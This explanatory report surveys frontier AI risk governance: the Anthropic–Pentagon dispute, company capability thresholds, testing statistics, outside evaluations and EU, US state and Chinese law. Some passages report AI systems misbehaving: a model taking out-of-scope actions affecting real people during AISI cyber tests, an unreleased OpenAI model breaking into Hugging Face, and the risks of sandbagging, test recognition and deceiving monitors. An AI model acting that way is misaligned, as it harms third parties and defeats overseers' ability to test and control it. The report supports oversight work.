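On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

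The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. Unless the court changes its mind, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling rejected the much broader measures, namely the president's order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

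### Whether contract terms can stand in for law

The government's best argument is that publicly accountable officials should decide how the military uses a model. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can remove the head of a software company. A promise to use a model only lawfully also includes every limit that legislators have set. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

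Michael gave an example of this uncertainty in a court declaration. By this account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Commanders cannot plan a defense that depends on phoning a supplier during an attack. The problem would be worse if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, since a single operation may depend on several companies' software.

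Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing military expertise. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what a product is unfit for. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes the military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports an argument that a government that finds a model unsuitable can decline to buy it. The Northern District of California likewise treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its vendor as undisputed. On this view, the government could reject Anthropic's terms but had no right to penalise the company for offering them.

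Even if Anthropic is right about all of this, its contract was a weak substitute for law, and it bound only one supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A supplier enforces its terms mainly by refusing to supply, which has little effect on a customer with alternatives. The terms can also change whenever the parties renegotiate, and Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions during the talks.

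Compliance with the terms was also almost impossible to check. The Northern District of California describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude or technically enforce the policy. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for requests, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring could not block requests. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. The policy therefore gave Anthropic far less of a veto than Michael's memo suggested, and it protected the public far less than its wording implied.

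Unlike contractual limits, restrictions trained into a model take effect whether or not the supplier monitors how it is used. The government also objected to these restrictions, and a better contract would not have resolved that part of its complaint. They can block legitimate users as well as dangerous ones, as the CDC found.

Anthropic's two limits need different solutions. The limit on lethal autonomous warfare was largely a warning that the product was not ready, which a supplier is well placed to give and to withdraw when the product improves. The limit on mass surveillance concerned what a government may do to its citizens, however well the software works, and a legislature should decide that. If Congress prohibited AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, the term "all lawful uses" would exclude it in every supplier's contract, and the government could no longer object that a private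 company had set the limit.

### Purpose, user or capability

A rule can cover AI systems based on what people use them for, who uses them, or what they can do.

The most common approach is to define scope by *purpose*. The AI Act's exclusion works this way, as did Anthropic's two limits. Bruun and colleagues report that many governments want rules for military AI to be based on how armed forces use the technology, not on the technology itself. Such a rule restricts harmful uses and leaves harmless ones alone. But applying it requires knowing the purpose, and outsiders don't know what a general-purpose model in a classified network is being used for. Purpose rules for defence therefore need overseers inside the government who have clearance and are independent of the people running the operation.

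A user's identity is easier to establish than the user's intent. However, armies run hospitals and payrolls, and civilian companies do military work, so a rule for "the military" covers harmless tasks and misses dangerous ones. Rules based on identity are more useful for granting exceptions. For example, the CDC had a legitimate need for answers that Anthropic would not want to give everyone, and the solution was to adjust the agency's access without loosening the safeguards for the public.

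A rule based on *capability* applies to the model itself, before anyone knows who will buy it, so it can still apply when a defence ministry becomes the customer. Such rules suit dangers that come from rare and powerful abilities. The D.C. Circuit notes, for example, that Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. But capability rules would have done little about either limit in the Pentagon dispute, which concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mass surveillance requires a model to read, sort and connect records, and office work requires the same abilities, so no threshold could prevent one and permit the other. Anthropic's concern about autonomous weapons was that the model was not capable enough to do the job reliably.

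A framework will usually need capability rules for the model, purpose rules for surveillance and the use of force, and user rules for access to restricted functions. Only capability rules would let a civilian regulator work without inspecting a defence ministry. This requires a military exclusion that exempts the armed forces' use of a model but leaves the developer's duties in place. The AI Act does this for systems sold to both civilian and military buyers, but a developer that sold only to defence ministries would probably have no duties under it.

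## Assessing the dangers of an advanced model

A capability rule works only if someone can find out what a model is able to do. Developers of frontier models put each new model through roughly the same version of the risk-management cycle. They list the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and set a *capability threshold* for each, the level of ability that would be dangerous. They then test the model, estimate the risk remaining with safeguards in place, and decide whether to release it.

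### General standards and the Seoul commitments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary standard for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibility, "map" means working out a system's context and possible harms, "measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means ranking the risks and responding to them. NIST sets no risk thresholds and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and make opposite decisions about the same model.

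ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation that adopts it to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, treat those risks, check its own work and correct any problems it finds. An accredited outside auditor can then certify the organisation. The certificate is useful evidence of a working management process, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. The standard contains no test, for example, of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

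At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish how they would test whether a model had reached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments created no outside body to overrule it.

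Anthropic had already published a framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and legislators in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

### Scenarios and thresholds

A useful threat scenario specifies who would do the harm and what currently stops them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In one, a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, gets significant help making and using a known type of weapon. In the other, a well-funded team wants to design a new weapon whose effects could rival those of COVID-19, and the model replaces a specialist with expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. The scenarios call for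 different safeguards because filters may be enough to stop an amateur, but a well-funded team might steal the model weights and run the model without filters.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels for each danger the company tracks. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, because it could do damage from inside the company.

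Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its early-warning tests are meant to raise an alarm some distance below each level, so that a model doesn't pass the level unnoticed between rounds of testing.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significant help for people with basic training; separately, a substitute for rare experts on new weapons | High: helps novices make known agents. Critical: helps experts make new ones, or does the work unaided | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
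| Cyber | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Loss of control | Widely trusted systems that could plausibly commit sabotage; automation of AI research | Thresholds for self-improvement only; autonomy still under study | Enough awareness and stealth that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control |

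The companies agree most closely on biological risks, where all of them ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. They differ more on cyberattacks, for which Anthropic has no formal threshold, though it puts cyber safeguards on its generally released models.

Loss of control is the hardest danger to turn into a threshold. Anthropic's first threshold concerns *misalignment*, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This threshold depends on how much people rely on the system and what it can access, as well as on the model's ability, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. The second concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic reaches it if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Doubling means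 two years of progress in one, so if the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

OpenAI tracks self-improvement but treats long-range autonomy and *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms, as research topics. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that was good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking might therefore not trigger those safeguards.

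### Testing, and who gets access

Developers usually test a model's abilities and its safeguards separately. To measure ability, they disable the filters and the training that make the model refuse, give it suitable tools, and let it try a task several times. To measure safeguards, they restore them and try to get around them. Success in an ability test proves that the model can do the task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a tester with better tools or more patience might have got it to succeed.

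Government institutes bring expertise that companies lack, including classified knowledge of weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Companies have given the institutes models with safeguards removed, as well as early versions of the safeguards. The agreements don't give the institutes the power to stop a release.

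Such tests can themselves cause harm. In August 2026, AISI reported an incident in a test that asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard, which makes its tests safer but less like the conditions in which people will use the model.

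Companies also let private evaluators examine their models, on varying terms. One is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, through the kind of remote connection that customers use. It also drew on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR judged the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. METR did the work unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

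METR has since gained much deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company hardware and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), but it can remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in assessing how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what was missing. Outsiders can now examine more than before, but the public still has to trust much of their judgement.

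### What a clean test result proves

A model may still be unsafe even if testers try 300 times to get harmful help from it and fail every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.00994, or roughly 1%.

A model that gives harmful help once in every hundred attempts would still pass this test about one time in twenty. A model with a higher rate would be even less likely to pass, so a pass rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The 1% is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from half a percent.

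For a model used by millions of people, that uncertainty is very large. If attackers made two million attempts of the kind tested, a 1% success rate would give them 20,000 successes. Most people who use a model never ask for anything dangerous, so the number of attempts is much smaller than the number of uses. But a determined attacker can keep trying, and at a 1% success rate, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

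More testing lowers the upper limit on the true rate slowly, because the limit is about three divided by the number of clean trials. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a single success. The trials would also have to be independent, and real ones rarely are. If testers write ten scenarios and reword each of them 30 times, and the model treats all the rewordings of a scenario alike, they have really run ten trials, and ten clean trials allow a true rate of up to 26%. Attackers also look for whatever the testers missed, rather than picking requests at random from the testers' list.

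Small tests are good at finding common failures but usually miss rare ones. AISI caught one behaviour that occurred in about a fifth of just 43 runs. A test of that size would have only a 4% chance of revealing behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring a model after release, however well it did in earlier tests.

### Estimating the remaining risk

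Assessing a model's danger means combining test results with judgements about who might attempt an attack, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Anthropic publishes this reasoning in its risk reports. On misalignment, the company argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. If some misalignment does exist, Anthropic expects its monitoring and other controls to make catastrophic harm unlikely.

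A layered argument is strong when its layers fail for different reasons, but these layers might fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the evidence about both its abilities and its aims would be weaker.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is METR's assessment of this argument. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's staff received their wider access, and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions in response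 to the company's comments.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But METR based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would gather, based on examples that the company had left out of the public version.

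This verdict is much less comforting than "low risk" suggests, because it depends on limited ability and would no longer hold once a model gained the missing ability. Anthropic released a stronger model less than three weeks after the review appeared. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the 186-page document, notes that the company had already raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

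### Deciding on release

The developer makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. In its risk reports, Anthropic states whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks, a looser test than keeping those risks below a fixed limit.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber abilities. Treating this uncertainty as a reason to act is sensible when the alternative is to wait for proof. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

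In between, OpenAI slowed its model development. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, as described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

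### Moving thresholds, weak tests and competition

Companies write their own thresholds, so they can change them when a model gets close. The most disputed case is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version required a model at a given threshold to have certain safeguards before deployment. The company had also committed to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it plans to take itself from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. For models that could help design new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, but recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat.

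Anthropic argues in its defence that risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an objection from a critic, Nathan Calvin, that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give adequate assurance of safety. Dario Amodei replied that the changes gave Anthropic necessary flexibility, and pointed to costly steps it had taken for safety, such as strict biological filters. GovAI thinks that, on balance, admitting constraints is better than keeping promises a company won't honour. That is reasonable, but a promise that lapses when competitors press ahead offers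 the public little protection at a time when it is especially needed.

A threshold can also become ineffective without being rewritten. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed a factor of two, although it thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning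 threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, which makes the two assessments harder to compare.

Revising a safety framework doesn't always weaken it. The 2025 critique of OpenAI's framework had warned that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities, and a little over a year later OpenAI had a model that might possess them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company then announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. At the same time, it extended monitoring and security further into training. Readers can judge a revision by whether it adds or removes duties, and whether the company made it before or after seeing the results it applies to.

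Underestimating a model can lead a developer to omit the safeguard that might have caught the mistake. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at or above a set level of ability use tools in training or testing, so this protection no longer depends on an accurate forecast for each model.

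Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have *saturated*, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The company therefore has to rely more on staff judgement and indirect measures. Estimates of how well safeguards work can also be wrong. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had for eleven months overlooked a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological requests, and it revised its earlier risk assessment. It deserves some credit for publishing this, but during those months it based its estimate of the remaining risk on protection that was partly missing.

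Competition strengthens each company's financial interest in judging its own model safe. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Outsiders also struggle to tell how much staff and authority a company gives to safety assessment. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

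Outside review corrects some of this bias. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic rated the risk as low, with less confidence than before. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Such reviews still depend on companies choosing to give evaluators access.

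Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is the right goal yet. Cotra argues that companies' statements about loss of control are too vague to verify, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to do well on those tests. On this view, evaluators should act more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that readers can check the evaluators' judgement as well as the company's. Anthropic said it redacted parts of the research assessment because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is legitimate, because details of how a company speeds up its research are useful to its rivals, but it also means that the public is least likely to see the evidence about a fast-growing danger. A body with legal access could examine such evidence without publishing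 it. Anthropic itself suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue for their models' safety and whether those arguments are good enough.

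## Writing risk management into national and EU law

By December 2026, the EU and California had made parts of this voluntary cycle compulsory for the largest AI developers, and New York was due to follow on 1 January 2027. In China, the government instead checks a chatbot before the public can use it.

### How a law turns a practice into a duty

A legislature must first decide which developers its law covers. Western laws mostly use a compute threshold, and some add a revenue test so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. The law then lists what a covered developer must do before releasing a model, such as testing for certain dangers or publishing a risk assessment. Legislatures usually leave the technical detail to others, because they can't pass a new statute every time a test becomes obsolete.

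The EU leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, while California and New York leave it largely to the developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough, but it makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own published framework.

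A company can protect itself under such a law by promising very little. It can also loosen a promise later, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. In May 2026, New York state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill that would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

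The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Developers of these models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause harm across the EU.

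The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as test results or the number of businesses that use it.

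Once a model has this status, its developer must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attackers. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but the Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess:

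- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort what large numbers of people believe or do

Manipulation is the least settled of the four. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its *Preparedness Framework* three months before the code appeared.

A signatory defines levels of risk in a framework, tests each model against them, and releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The signatory makes this decision itself, but by the time of release it sends a report explaining its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the signatory searched and found nobody qualified.

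Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it as evidence that they comply with the Act, while the rest have to show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in summer 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, but it must still comply with the Act itself. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

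In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. EU legislators separated the AI part and passed it quickly so that it would take effect before the next set of duties began on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The AI part entered into force on 27 July.

The omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that the Act defines by use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for many of these systems. The rules for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices will apply from August 2028. The postponement somewhat weakens security, because the category includes AI that helps keep power and water supplies safe.

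The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. The AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and penalise on 2 August 2026, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members not to mistake the omnibus for a general slowdown in enforcement. The omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office, rather than 27 national authorities, therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model.

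### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key parts of the act to a report the state commissioned from experts. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Both laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but their main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

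These large developers must publish a framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

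Smaller frontier developers have to publish much less. Under the RAISE Act, their report must include the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, as well as a website and a way to contact the company. A company with revenue of $400 million could train one of the world's most powerful models and publish nothing about whether the model helps people build weapons, as long as the company made no misleading statements on the subject.

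Both states also require large developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This is one of the laws' most useful provisions, because a model can do damage before its release. Neither law lets the state stop a release.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have gone further, prohibiting developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, has no such prohibition. "Unreasonable" is a vague standard, but the state replaced it with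 a different kind of rule, a duty to disclose.

New York kept some provisions that California's law lacks, according to Davis Polk's comparison of the two. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed regulations. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. New York left out California's whistleblower protections. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026, which was the only one of the three to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

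### China's rules and safety framework

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public in mainland China a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The laws above give no Western government this control over releases.

The assessment mainly concerns content. Technical requirements from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, list 31 risks, from threats to state power and "socialist values" to discrimination and copyright infringement. In one test, people check at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. That pass mark may be workable for offensive or politically forbidden text, but it would be useless for weapons, since a model that helped with one dangerous request in ten could pass.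 The 2023 rules also don't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, so they miss the internal risks that California and New York now ask about.

China addresses catastrophic risks mainly through guidance. Version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's direction, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends that developers grade such risks and prepare for them, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to stronger monitoring and supervision of AI risks but sets no test or threshold.

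| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage test | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500m revenue | Same as California | Public service that can influence opinion |
| Before release | Notify, test, reduce risks | Publish framework and risk summary | Same, plus ownership statement | Pass assessment and register |
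| Source of detail | Code of practice | Developer's own framework | Developer's framework and state regulations | National standards |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023 |

### The federal attempt to override state laws

Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called *pre-emption*. Opponents of state AI laws have tried to use this power since 2025. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

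President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some grants, but California's law stays in force until Congress or a court displaces it.

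Lawsuits can still pressure a state. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on giving notice, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The suits may not have caused the change, and the Colorado law wasn't aimed at frontier models. The administration's approach to those models is voluntary. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

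The most serious legislative attempt to pre-empt state laws comes from two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June they published a draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After heavy criticism, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets.

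In exchange, the bill would create federal duties stronger than those in California or New York. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation, which would have access to unredacted records and judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or use, at first for up to 45 days. Trading SB 53 for these powers would probably improve security, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them.

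On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that would change the clause to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether this would leave industry with the same patchwork it has now. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" if, for example, it requires faster reports but weaker audits. The bill has not advanced since it was referred to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. As of December 2026, SB 53 therefore remains in force and the RAISE Act is on schedule.

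### Working out the compute threshold

Training compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. For the most common kind of language model, the estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the model weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. To process a token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these *active* parameters.

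Take a model with 400 billion active parameters (4 × 10¹¹) and 30 trillion training tokens (3 × 10¹³):

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵

The result is about seven times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but only 72% of the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. The developer would have to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks, but neither state law would apply. The same model would exceed the states' threshold if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens. It would also do so if the developer used another 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, because both states count later training towards the total.

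### Why compute thresholds become outdated

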